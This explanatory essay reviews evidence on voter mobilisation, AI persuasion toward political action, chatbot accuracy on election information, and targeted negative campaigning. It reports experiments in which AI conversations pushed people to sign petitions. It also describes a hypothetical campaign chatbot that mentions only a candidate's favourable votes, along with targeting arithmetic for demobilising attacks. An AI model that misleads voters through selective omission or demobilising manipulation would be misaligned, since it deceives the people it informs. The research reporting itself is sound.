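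Those extra voters might not have helped the group's candidate either, because Defend Our Courts texted people it had classed as undecided. If the 2,750 split evenly between the two judges, the margin would stay the same. To gain votes through mobilisation, a campaign has to contact people who already support it.

### Advertisements about an issue

A campaign can try to make the election seem important to people instead of reminding them to vote. Haenschen tested this in Texas before the 2018 midterms with a progressive group that wanted to reach young people who rarely voted. The trial included 871,479 voters under 40 in ten urban and suburban counties. For seven weeks, each of four random groups of 40,000 got Facebook advertisements about one issue, either abortion rights, health care, immigration or gun control. Everyone else was in the control group.

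Haenschen (2023), in *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout*, found no overall effect on turnout. Turnout was 0.04 percentage points lower among people assigned to any of the advertisements than in the control group, a difference well within the range of chance. The abortion advertisements had the largest estimated increase, 0.49 percentage points, but this could also be due to chance.

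In competitive congressional districts, however, the abortion advertisements raised turnout by 1.66 points, while the other three issues still had no effect. Haenschen concludes that such advertisements work only when the message, the audience and the election all fit, and that the effect was mostly on women. This is some of the best evidence that tailoring by issue can raise turnout, but it isn't strong. She looked at several kinds of district and voter, so one positive result is less surprising than if she had looked at only one. The estimates for women and for everyone else in the competitive districts were also fairly close, at 1.86 and 1.42 points. The difference between women and men was much clearer in heavily Republican counties, where the advertisements raised turnout by 1.63 points among women and 0.20 among men.

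Haenschen and Jennings (2019) found in *Mobilizing Millennial Voters with Targeted Internet Advertisements* that targeted banner advertisements raised turnout among young voters in a Dallas city election, but only in competitive districts, where the effect was about half a percentage point. Perhaps an advertisement works when a close race already has people thinking about voting. But the three experiments in *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) did not increase registration, and the paper describes most earlier results on turnout as null.

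### How an unchanged average can hide a changed electorate

One explanation for all these null results is that the messages tested are too small a part of what voters see. A pollster once compared this kind of test to giving people one potato chip and then checking their health. In Haenschen's experiment, the budget bought about 13 showings for each person assigned to the advertisements.

This objection doesn't apply to an experiment from the 2020 presidential election. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It chose voters with middling scores for Trump support (30 to 70) and for turnout (20 to 80), and later narrowed the audience to those listed in its data as less educated or less interested in politics. Before starting, it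 randomly selected a group to receive none of its advertisements.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,711,547 people in the advertising group with 287,735 in the control group. Facebook could match only about 60 per cent of the advertising group to accounts, and those people were shown ads an average of 754 times each. Even so, the advertising changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points (confidence interval −0.30 to +0.17). About 54.6 per cent of people in each group voted.

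The effects on the two candidates' supporters seem to have differed. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people with Trump support scores of 30 to 40, who leaned towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those with scores of 60 to 70, who leaned towards Trump. The example below applies these changes to a million voters in each group, assuming that 55 per cent of each would otherwise have voted.

| | Biden leaners who vote | Trump leaners who vote | Overall turnout |
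|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advertisements | 550,000 | 550,000 | 55.00% |
| With the advertisements | 554,000 | 547,000 | 55.05% |

With the advertisements, 4,000 more Biden leaners vote and 3,000 fewer Trump leaners do, so Biden leaners now outnumber Trump leaners by 7,000 among those who vote. Overall turnout hardly changes, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the advertisements had no effect.

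If the people who changed their behaviour were typical of their groups, the advertisements would improve Biden's margin by about 2,100 votes. With a typical Trump support score of 35, every 100 extra Biden leaners at the polls would include about 35 Trump voters, so they would improve Biden's margin by about 30 votes. If everyone voted the way they leaned, the advertisements would improve his margin by the full 7,000.

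Acronym spent about $2.68 for each voter it meant to reach, or $5.4 million for the two million in the example. Each vote added to the margin would then cost between $770 and $2,550. The cost per vote doesn't account for anyone who switched from Trump to Biden, because the researchers had no data on how people voted.

For the same reason, Aggarwal and colleagues can't say why turnout among Trump leaners would fall. The advertisements may have lowered their opinion of Trump enough to stop them voting for him, or may have dampened their enthusiasm without changing their opinion. The early advertisements were mostly attacks on Trump, so the result also bears on whether negative campaigning reduces turnout.

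The evidence for opposite effects is tentative. The estimated fall in turnout among Trump leaners is 0.3 points, with a standard error of the same size, so it could easily be due to chance. Only the 0.7-point difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and narrowly so (p = 0.036). Because party registration was missing for 72 per cent of the sample, the researchers divided voters by support score instead. They decided this after seeing data on early voting but before seeing the final turnout. Acronym had also lost some of its records, so the analysis leaves out everyone over 55.

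Most of the difference came from early voting, where it was 1.0 point in Biden's favour, compared with 0.3 points in Trump's favour among people who voted in person. Some of the advertisements' apparent effect on early voting may therefore have come from Biden leaners who would have voted later anyway, much as with Vote.org's early-voting texts.

Aggarwal and colleagues expect similar future campaigns to have similarly small effects. They also think it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the election result. At Acronym's prices, that sum would pay for a programme covering about 56,000 people.

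### Petitions and donations

There is more evidence on how AI conversations affect other kinds of participation. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, language models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Signing required going to a separate web page, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to hear from the organisation behind the petition. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling, and then got the same chance to sign.

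In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are as large as those in many experiments with canvassers or direct messages, and much larger than the effect of any text on turnout.

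The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people to act. Telling the model to argue from facts about the issue, which had worked best for changing opinions, raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, even though plan-making texts had not raised turnout in 2016. This approach may work better in a conversation, because the person has to answer. Letting the model choose among all the methods during the conversation raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

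Conversations that changed opinions more did not produce more signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight methods in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These tests are weak, since with only eight methods a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, but they give reason to doubt that the most persuasive chatbot in an opinion experiment would also be the best at getting people to vote.

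The conversations changed opinions mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already agreed with it. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this as the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. If they are right, a campaign should use its chatbot to persuade undecided people and to help supporters plan how to take part.

However, signing a petition is much easier than voting. The participants were already at a screen and earning about £12 an hour, whereas a voter has to remember the election days later and leave the house. The effects were also smaller when participants had to give money or make more effort. In the first experiment, they could give the organisation part of a bonus of 50 pence to £4, and the conversations raised the average gift by 8 pence. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to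 100 times. The conversations added 2.3 clicks, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

Hackenburg and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in another experiment on giving. After AI had beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, they tested it against 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Both asked people by text to donate real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. But canvassers usually meet people face to face, so texting removed one of their main advantages.

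Effects found among paid participants can disappear in an actual election. Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a public information campaign that tried to increase conservative Texans' trust in elections in 2024. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, but AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that the campaign raised neither general confidence in elections nor turnout.

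### Who gets left out

Campaigns can raise turnout while making the electorate less representative. Suppose half of a state's registered voters have a 70 per cent chance of voting and the other half a 30 per cent chance. If campaigns raise turnout by 2 points in the first half and ignore the second, overall turnout rises from 50 to 51 per cent, but the gap between the two halves grows from 40 points to 42. If the people who rarely vote are poorer or younger, politicians have slightly less reason to listen to them.

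In *Increasing Inequality*, Enos, Fowler and Vavreck (2014) reanalysed earlier turnout experiments and found that, on the whole, the programmes widened the turnout gap, because they raised turnout more among people already fairly likely to vote than among people who seldom did. Even the Michigan letters went to unusually reliable voters. Turnout was 29.7 per cent among households in the experiment that got no letter, compared with 17.7 per cent among all the state's registered voters.

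Vote Forward's letters in Wisconsin seemed to do the opposite, working better where fewer people would have voted without them. These results may be consistent if contact mostly affects people who are already close to voting. In a prominent election, habitual voters will turn out regardless, so a letter can only move occasional voters. When few people are paying attention, as in a quiet primary, occasional voters may be too unlikely to vote for a letter to make a difference, and it may move habitual voters instead.

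The effect of a reminder also depends on who receives it. In Norway, text reminders had their strongest effects on young voters and immigrants, who usually vote less. In Finland, they worked best on people who rarely voted, and some of the effect spread to others in the same household. These results suggest that reminders can narrow the turnout gap if they go to everyone. An American party has little reason to remind everyone, because reminding a voter whose preference it doesn't know may produce a vote for the other side.

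Only about 35 to 40 per cent of the people assigned to Haenschen's online advertisements received them, and Facebook's delivery algorithm probably favoured people it predicted would respond. Similarly, the few people who reply to a chatbot's political text are likely to be more interested in politics than those who don't.

AI could still increase participation by making it cheap enough for campaigns to contact unlikely supporters. If a text costs five cents and raises turnout by a quarter of a percentage point, each extra vote costs $20, so a campaign could afford to text many people who aren't worth a canvasser's time. Translation would also help campaigns reach people whom English-language campaigns have missed.

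Texts sent to phone numbers in the voter file can't reach people who aren't registered or whose numbers are out of date. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters in Rhode Island* describes an attempt to text people with inactive registrations, using phone numbers from outside the official records. In Rhode Island, at least 10 per cent of those who got a text updated their registration within a month, compared with 9 per cent of those who didn't. In Ohio, the figures by Election Day were 5 and 4 per cent. If the groups were otherwise alike, the texts led about one in every hundred recipients to update their registration. An election office may think that is worth the money, but a party will pay for it only where it expects most of those people to vote for its candidates.

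## Effects on what voters know and on what politicians hear

A campaign message can leave someone better informed even if it doesn't change how she votes or whether she turns out. With tailored messaging, the woman in Philadelphia could ask a chatbot in Vietnamese whether a candidate has voted to cut money for clinics, and get an answer instead of a leaflet about taxes. A campaign that knew she relied on a clinic could also raise the subject, in Vietnamese, without waiting for her to ask.

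How much a voter learns from a chatbot depends heavily on its sources. Most experiments so far have tested assistants that draw on neutral sources, whereas a campaign's chatbot draws on the campaign's own material.

### Assistants that answer from neutral sources

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues built a chatbot that explains where the parties stand on whichever issues the user cares about. They tested it in three experiments on nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. Macdonald (2026) reports that it improved the voters' knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they had said were important, and by about 4 points on other issues. It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

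This is good evidence that people learn more when the conversation is about their own concerns, which also means they learn unevenly. If a voter cares about two issues out of ten, and her knowledge rises by 13 points on those two and 4 points on the other eight, her average gain is about 6 points. She may be happy with that, since the two issues she picked will probably decide her vote.

Sevi's team tried to prevent false answers with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a chosen set of documents, here party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and the language model writes its answer from the passages retrieved. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, used the same technique with California's official voter guide, which was 144 pages long in 2024. They quizzed 1,463 California voters, each about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal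 penalties. About half could consult the guide itself during the quiz, and the rest could ask a chatbot that answered only from the guide.

| Outcome | With the voter guide | Change with BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | −0.9 pp* |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | +13.7 pp |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | +5.5 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | −6.9 seconds |
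| Clicked a link to read about another measure | 6.8% | +4.8 pp |
| Correct answers a week later, with no source to consult | 66.2% | −0.3 pp* |
| Said they had voted on the measure | 85.0% | −0.7 pp* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The answers to the basic questions were on the first page or two of the guide, and the chatbot helped with details further in. But about a third of the messages people sent it were quiz questions copied and pasted, so the 13.7 points mostly measure how well people could look things up. A week later, the two groups knew the same amount.

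That isn't necessarily a failure. Someone filling in a mail ballot at home needs to look up what a measure does, but it hardly matters if she forgets later. Forgetting would matter more if she voted at a polling place, or if the aim was to help her follow politics better.

BallotBot also roughly halved how often people were sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues take this to mean that people judged their own knowledge better. However, the fall was almost exactly as large as the fall in wrong answers, so people may just have had fewer mistakes to be sure about.

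The experiment provides little evidence about turnout. Only 901 people gave usable answers about voting, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −5 to +4 points. A study of that size could not detect a quarter-point increase in turnout from a text message.

A second American assistant used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. The comparison group could use any source of election information they liked, as voters normally would. People who used the AI assistant reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates whose policies were closer to their own views.

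The last of these results may be the most valuable because it suggests that the guide helped people vote for what they wanted. The result on voting is weaker because it concerns only the intention to vote, which is much easier than voting. The team plans to test a similar assistant with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose tool works alongside the voter's actual ballot.

Since the late 1980s, Europeans have been able to use neutral voting tools, which are questionnaires that match their opinions with parties. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which concluded that these tools increased turnout and modestly improved knowledge. But Sevi says they tend to attract people who are already well informed. A chatbot might appeal to others. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), participants preferred a chatbot's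 personalised explanations to the usual questionnaire, which they found overwhelming, though the researchers interviewed only ten people.

"Neutral" also describes what the designers intend, which may differ from what the tool does. Wahl.Chat, a tool for Germany's 2025 election, promised neutral answers based on the parties' programmes. According to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), it also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to bring in material from the web. A user who trusted it because it relied on party programmes would also have been relying on that web material.

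### Reaching voters in their own language

Translation can help people understand political messages in languages they don't know. In December 2023, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave a speech in Hindi in Varanasi while an AI system translated it into Tamil for members of the audience. During the general election the following spring, Indian politicians also used AI copies of their voices to phone voters, sometimes greeting them by name. Unlike the translation, a greeting by name gives voters no political information. Nobody seems to have measured what Indian voters learned from either the translated speech or the calls.

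Errors are a bigger danger in a language that few people in the sender's office can read. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six general chatbots in June 2026 on 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and checked the answers against official information. The answers were accurate and complete 71 per cent of the time in English and 55 per cent of the time in Spanish.

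Most of the gap came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the voter is eligible. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots answered fully 77 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent in Spanish. Spanish answers were also more often outdated or false, at 18 per cent compared with 12 per cent in English.

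The choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89 per cent in English to 82 in Spanish, but it was still more reliable in Spanish than its rivals were in English, except perhaps Google's Gemini, at 84. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 to 38. These figures are approximate because the researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states because their voting rules had recently changed or been disputed.

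They didn't test Vietnamese, but the chatbots probably do no better in it than in Spanish, since they have much less Vietnamese text about American elections to learn from. Poor translation could therefore give the woman in Philadelphia a fluent answer that omits the deadline she needs, and she would have no easy way to notice.

### How often general chatbots give wrong answers about voting

Most voters will never hear of BallotBot. If they use AI to learn about an election, they will probably ask a general chatbot or read the AI summary above their search results.

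Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information vary widely. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8 per cent of US voters had used a chatbot for this purpose. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey, which found that two in five Americans use AI for it. The wording of the survey questions may account for much of the difference, since 60 per cent of American adults read AI search summaries and many of them may not think of that as using a chatbot.

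Estimates of the error rate vary even more. In early 2024, expert testers judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* One answer wrongly stated that Californians could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found much lower error rates for ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In a second round in January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers.

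An answer can contain no errors and still leave out information voters need. In the same round, ChatGPT omitted some of the candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 per cent of its answers. Google's summaries mentioned it in 56 per cent, before Google began replacing them with lists of links partway through the study. When people asked for their nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the official site 88 per cent of the time, because it couldn't look up the address itself.

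The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good later commissioned an analysis of seven AI products during the midterm campaign. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the products' 151,872 answers about 63 battleground races contained plenty of inaccurate and outdated information about both voting and the candidates. Some products were substantially more accurate than others, and the answers to English and Spanish questions differed significantly.

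Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. The British think tank Demos got misinformation in response to 34 per cent of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Some answers included the false claim that voters needed to show identification at polling stations.

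In the hardest test, Schaul and Duncan of The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county, and got more than 3,000 guides. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT included a Senate race that didn't exist. In 48 per cent of the guides, the chatbots didn't name the address's congressional district. Wilkins reports that they named the wrong district in 22 per cent of the remaining guides, which leaves about 41 per cent of all guides with the right one. Many of the mistakes came from websites that also seemed to be AI-generated.

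The tests asked different things, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. The date of a general election is easier to get right because it is the same for everyone and is on thousands of websites. Candidate lists and districts are harder, because the lists change every week during filing season and the correct district depends on the exact address. Rules that have recently changed are also difficult. De la Fuente and colleagues asked models whether Pennsylvania voters would be notified of a mistake on their mail ballot. Every model answered, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they couldn't.

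These errors have probably misled few voters so far. If 8 per cent of voters each ask a chatbot one question about voting procedures, and 12 per cent of the answers could seriously mislead them, about one voter in a hundred gets such an answer. Many of them will still vote successfully. If 40 per cent of voters asked, five times as many would get such an answer, and people who ask in Spanish would be disproportionately affected.

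What these voters would otherwise have done also matters. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist who ran the eight-week assistant experiment and helped to build Sevi's chatbot, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few people would spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI, but that AI tools had become increasingly accurate. He still preferred tools that used a curated and verified database, as BallotBot did.

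### What a voter can learn from a campaign's chatbot

A campaign's chatbot may also use a curated database, but the sender curates it, as Defend Our Courts did in Wisconsin. This makes the chatbot an excellent source for some questions, such as what the candidate promises to do about clinics or when she will next be in town, because the campaign knows the answers best.

Personalisation becomes a problem when the voter wants to judge the candidate. Suppose the candidate has cast ten votes on health care, and the woman in Philadelphia would approve of six and disapprove of four. His chatbot could tell her about only the six, and describe them accurately. A fact-checker would find no errors in the conversation, but the woman would think she agreed with his record much more than she does.

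She can correct for this to some extent if she knows who is talking to her. People expect a salesman to leave out the drawbacks, so she might ask directly whether the candidate has ever voted to cut health spending. If the chatbot changed the subject, she could learn something from that. But this works only if she knows enough to ask and notices that she didn't get an answer, and the voters with the most to learn are the least likely to do either.

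One-sided material can still help voters. California's official guide, BallotBot's only source, includes arguments and rebuttals written by supporters and opponents of each measure. These arguments are as partisan as any campaign text, but readers benefit because the guide prints them side by side, along with an impartial analysis. A voter who questioned both candidates' chatbots could get some of the same benefit, but most people don't reply to even one.

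A tool can also give voters opposing arguments. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, an assistant that answers questions about ballot measures. It also has a mode that presents strong arguments against the user's position and another that asks what would change the user's mind. A campaign has an obvious reason not to offer its own supporters the mode that argues against their position.

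No experiment seems to have measured what voters learn from a candidate's chatbot, as opposed to how much it persuades them. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving one group a campaign's chatbot and another a neutral one, then testing both groups on the two candidates' records, including the unflattering parts. Asking people whether they felt informed would not be enough. In the British contest with champion debaters, participants said they learned more from the AI that made more claims, and they were poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

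### When every voter hears something different

Personalisation could make politics harder to follow even if every message were accurate. When a candidate makes a promise on television, her opponent can attack it and a journalist can ask how she will pay for it, but they may never hear of a promise she texts to 500 people.

Suppose a candidate for governor expects a budget surplus of $3 billion. She texts parents that she will spend $2 billion on childcare, drivers that she will spend $2 billion on roads, and each of three other groups that she will spend $2 billion on whatever it cares about most. Each promise is affordable on its own, and a voter who reads only one has no reason to doubt it. Together they cost $10 billion. She can't keep them all after the election, and each group voted for a different programme.

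The usual reply is that such promises don't stay secret. Facebook and Google keep public archives of the political advertisements they carry, so reporters can look up what a campaign told other people. In October 2024, 404 Media exposed a group called Future Coalition PAC, which was clearly counting on each of its audiences not to see what it told the other. Its advertisements presented Kamala Harris to Muslim voters in Michigan as a firm friend of Israel and to Jewish voters in Pennsylvania as too sympathetic to the Palestinians.

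Texts and chatbot conversations don't appear in those archives. Recipients can still take screenshots, but the smaller the audience, the less likely it is that a reporter will see the message. If one recipient in 10,000 shows a text to a reporter, a message to 100,000 people will almost certainly reach one, while a message to 500 people has only a 5 per cent chance. If a campaign sent 200 different versions to 500 people each, reporters would see about ten of them. They would probably notice if the versions constantly contradicted each other. If only two did, the chance that reporters would see both is about one in 400.

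A chatbot conversation is with one voter, and the campaign may not have read it. If the chatbot overstates the candidate's commitment to a clinic, the voter may remember a promise that nobody on the campaign knows about.

Another reply is that democracy has never required every voter to follow every issue. Political scientists call groups of people who care a lot about one subject and keep track of it "issue publics". Examples are gun owners who follow gun laws and nurses who follow hospital budgets. A promise about clinics will soon reach people who know whether it is realistic, even if nobody else hears about it. On this view, tailoring gives each public the information it wants, much as Sevi's chatbot did.

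This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that voters no longer hear the same things, but a poor one to the budget example, because the nurses can check the promise about clinics without ever learning of the one about roads. Somebody who can see all the promises has to add them up.

There is little evidence that candidates make incompatible promises to different voters. The British study that Baldwin-Philippi cites found that campaigns mostly repeated their national themes, and Trump's targeted attacks on Clinton in 2016 resembled what he was saying in public. Future Coalition PAC was an outside group attacking a candidate, not making promises for one. A candidate has more to lose, since she will have to face both audiences if they learn what she told each of them. But researchers are least likely to see the promises that would best support the objection.

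General chatbots could divide voters in a similar way without any campaign intending it. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by Adam Berinsky and other researchers on how chatbots' answers differ from person to person. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but Berinsky warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

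Some of the variation comes from how people phrase their questions. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about the rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked more general questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A voter who didn't already know to ask about the rule might therefore never learn that it existed.

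### Whether campaigns are listening

Letters and television advertisements only carry information to voters, while a chatbot also collects their replies. Ace Parsi, the congressional candidate in West Virginia, hoped that chatbots would make people feel his campaign was listening.

It is easier for a campaign to make voters feel heard than to listen to them. One way to tell the difference is to look at what a voter's reply can change. Suppose the woman in Philadelphia writes that her clinic has cut its hours. If the campaign just sends her more messages about health care, it has collected data but hasn't listened to her. Listening would mean that the candidate reads that hundreds of people have complained about clinic hours and decides to do something about it. The campaign can use the same message for both purposes, and she can't tell from the chatbot's sympathetic answer how hers will be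 used.

Politicians could learn valuable things from voters' replies to campaign texts. A pollster learns only about the subjects on the questionnaire, and few pollsters would think to ask about clinic hours, for example. People who reply to a text can raise any subject, in whatever language they speak. Small campaigns that can't afford a poll might learn a lot this way.

The replies are a poor guide to how common a concern is, though. Suppose 10 per cent of voters are worried about clinics, and 2 per cent of them reply to a text, compared with 0.8 per cent of everyone else. The overall reply rate is then about 0.9 per cent, as in Wisconsin, but 22 per cent of the replies come from people worried about clinics. A politician who treated the replies as a poll would think the worry was more than twice as common as it is. Angry people are probably more likely to reply than contented people, so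 the replies would also make the public look angrier than it is.

The replies are also unrepresentative because campaigns send fewer texts to loyal supporters and firm opponents. A candidate who relied on the replies would hear less from these voters, although he would represent them too if he won.

No candidate will read ten thousand conversations with voters, so a language model has to summarise them, grouping similar complaints and selecting which to mention. An unusual problem that affects forty families may go unnoticed under a heading such as "health care costs". The campaign could reduce this risk by having someone spend an afternoon reading a random sample of the original messages.

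Voters who use Resistbot, the service whose reminders raised turnout in Wisconsin in 2019, choose the subject of their messages and know that their words are going to Congress. With a campaign's chatbot, the campaign usually starts the conversation and decides where the voter's words go.

There seems to be no public evidence yet that a candidate has changed a position because of what voters told a chatbot. Vendors mostly advertise voters' replies as a way to choose audiences and improve later messages. A campaign that wanted to show it was listening could publish the most common complaints and say what the candidate intended to do about each. This would also let opponents and journalists read its answers.

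## Whether targeting makes campaigns more negative

A candidate has no reason to have his chatbot mention the four health votes that the woman in Philadelphia would dislike, but his opponent has a strong reason to tell her about them. The main argument for negative campaigning is that candidates leave out their failures, so voters learn about them mostly from rivals. The political scientist John Geer defended negative campaigning in *In Defense of Negativity* (2006). A rival who gets the facts wrong also risks being corrected by the candidate she attacked, who knows the record best.

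The candidate can make that correction only if he finds out about the attack. If the text about the clinic goes only to people who worry about losing their care, he may never get to reply that he has not proposed closing any clinic. Critics also worry that attacks, even true ones, put people off politics altogether. Someone who hears for two months that both candidates are crooks may conclude there is no point in voting.

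### What attacks do

The fear that political attacks discourage people from voting comes in large part from one set of experiments. In *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) showed people advertisements that differed in tone but were otherwise alike in picture and sound. Those who saw a negative version were less likely to say they would vote. The researchers estimated that negative campaigning reduced turnout by about 5 per cent, and many others then tried to check this estimate.

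Wattenberg and Brians (1999), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, found in national election surveys that people who remembered negative presidential advertisements were no less likely to vote than others. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who remember political advertisements are probably more interested in politics to begin with.

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) is a meta-analysis that averages the 294 relevant findings from the 111 studies of negative campaigning available by mid-2006. The table gives its main estimates in standard deviations, adjusted for sample size and measurement error.

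| Outcome | Number of findings | Average effect of negative campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02* |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04* |
| Intention to vote at all | 21 | −0.02* |
| Actual turnout | 36 | +0.03 |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 |
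| Feeling able to influence politics | 21 | −0.04 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Attacks make people like both the target and the attacker less. The two estimates come mostly from different studies, and the ten studies that measured both don't show clearly which candidate is hurt more. Attacks don't reliably win votes or generally lower turnout. They slightly increase knowledge, which gives Geer's defence some support. They also slightly reduce trust, and these losses could add up over many elections.

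Many consultants would find this hard to believe, because they remember attacks that seemed to work. The usual example is George H. W. Bush's win over Michael Dukakis in 1988, but according to Lau and colleagues, Geer showed that Bush had already overtaken Dukakis before his famous attack advertisements began, and that Dukakis attacked as early and as often. People tend to forget the failures. In New Jersey's 2005 election for governor, Republicans ran an advertisement in which the Democratic candidate's former wife criticised him, and he turned a close race into an easy win.

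Some attacks can work even when the average effect is near zero. Candidates who are losing may attack more, which would make attacks look less effective in studies of real campaigns than they are. An attack may also work on some voters and backfire on others. The Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* concludes that attacks hurt the target only at certain times and among a small minority who are receptive to negativity, and that the effect on votes soon fades. This finding is discouraging for a campaign that sends everyone the same commercial, but may be more useful to one that can pick its audience.

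The timing of attacks matters for turnout too. In *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, Krupnikov (2011) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they ignored when people saw the attacks. Her theory is that an attack can keep people from voting if it comes after they have chosen a candidate and targets that candidate. An earlier attack may help them choose. In *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout* (2014), Krupnikov used a single dataset to show that attacks can raise turnout at one time and lower it at another.

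Carl, from the earlier example, would have a reason to be disappointed if his candidate were attacked in late October, but he probably wouldn't switch sides, so he might not vote at all. The same attack might help Marta, who is undecided in that example, make up her mind. A campaign with good support scores can tell Carl from Marta, so it could use late attacks to demobilise the other side. There is little evidence that this works on a large scale. Even the small fall in turnout among Trump leaners in Acronym's experiment could easily be due to chance.

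In a race with more than two serious candidates, one candidate's attack on another can help a third. *Positive spillovers from negative campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports a field experiment during a mayoral election in a mid-sized Italian town. Volunteers for one challenger canvassed some randomly chosen precincts with a positive message and others with criticism of the incumbent. The criticism mainly benefited the third candidate, who had neither attacked anyone nor been attacked.

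The first experiment covered only 55 precincts, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but a second experiment with an invented election produced the same pattern. In the second, the attack did not harm the incumbent, and the attacker lost a good deal of support to the third candidate. Participants thought the attacker was less cooperative, more extreme and less likely to run a successful government. American general elections rarely have a strong third candidate, but primaries often do.

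### Why targeting might encourage attacks

The studies above suggest a simple way to decide whether an attack is worthwhile. Backlash is the support that a sender loses because people dislike the message or how it was made, so:

net gain = support the opponent loses − backlash against the sender

Suppose, as an invented example, that a town has 100,000 voters, of whom 20,000 don't mind attacks and 80,000 dislike them. When voters see an attack, the opponent loses the votes of 2 per cent of the tolerant group and 1 per cent of the others, while the sender loses 0.5 per cent of the tolerant group and 1.5 per cent of the others. Everyone who abandons a candidate stays at home. With these figures, the choice of audience can turn a net loss of votes into a net gain.

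| Who receives the attack | Votes the opponent loses | Votes the sender loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,200 | 1,300 | −100 |
| The 20,000 who don't mind attacks | 400 | 100 | +300 |
| 20,000 people, 60 per cent of whom don't mind attacks | 320 | 180 | +140 |
| 20,000 people chosen at random | 240 | 260 | −20 |

A campaign that had to address the whole town would do better not to attack, but one that could send the attack only to tolerant voters would gain 300 votes. Its targeting wouldn't need to be very accurate, since in this example the attack breaks even if a quarter of the recipients are tolerant, compared with a fifth of the town.

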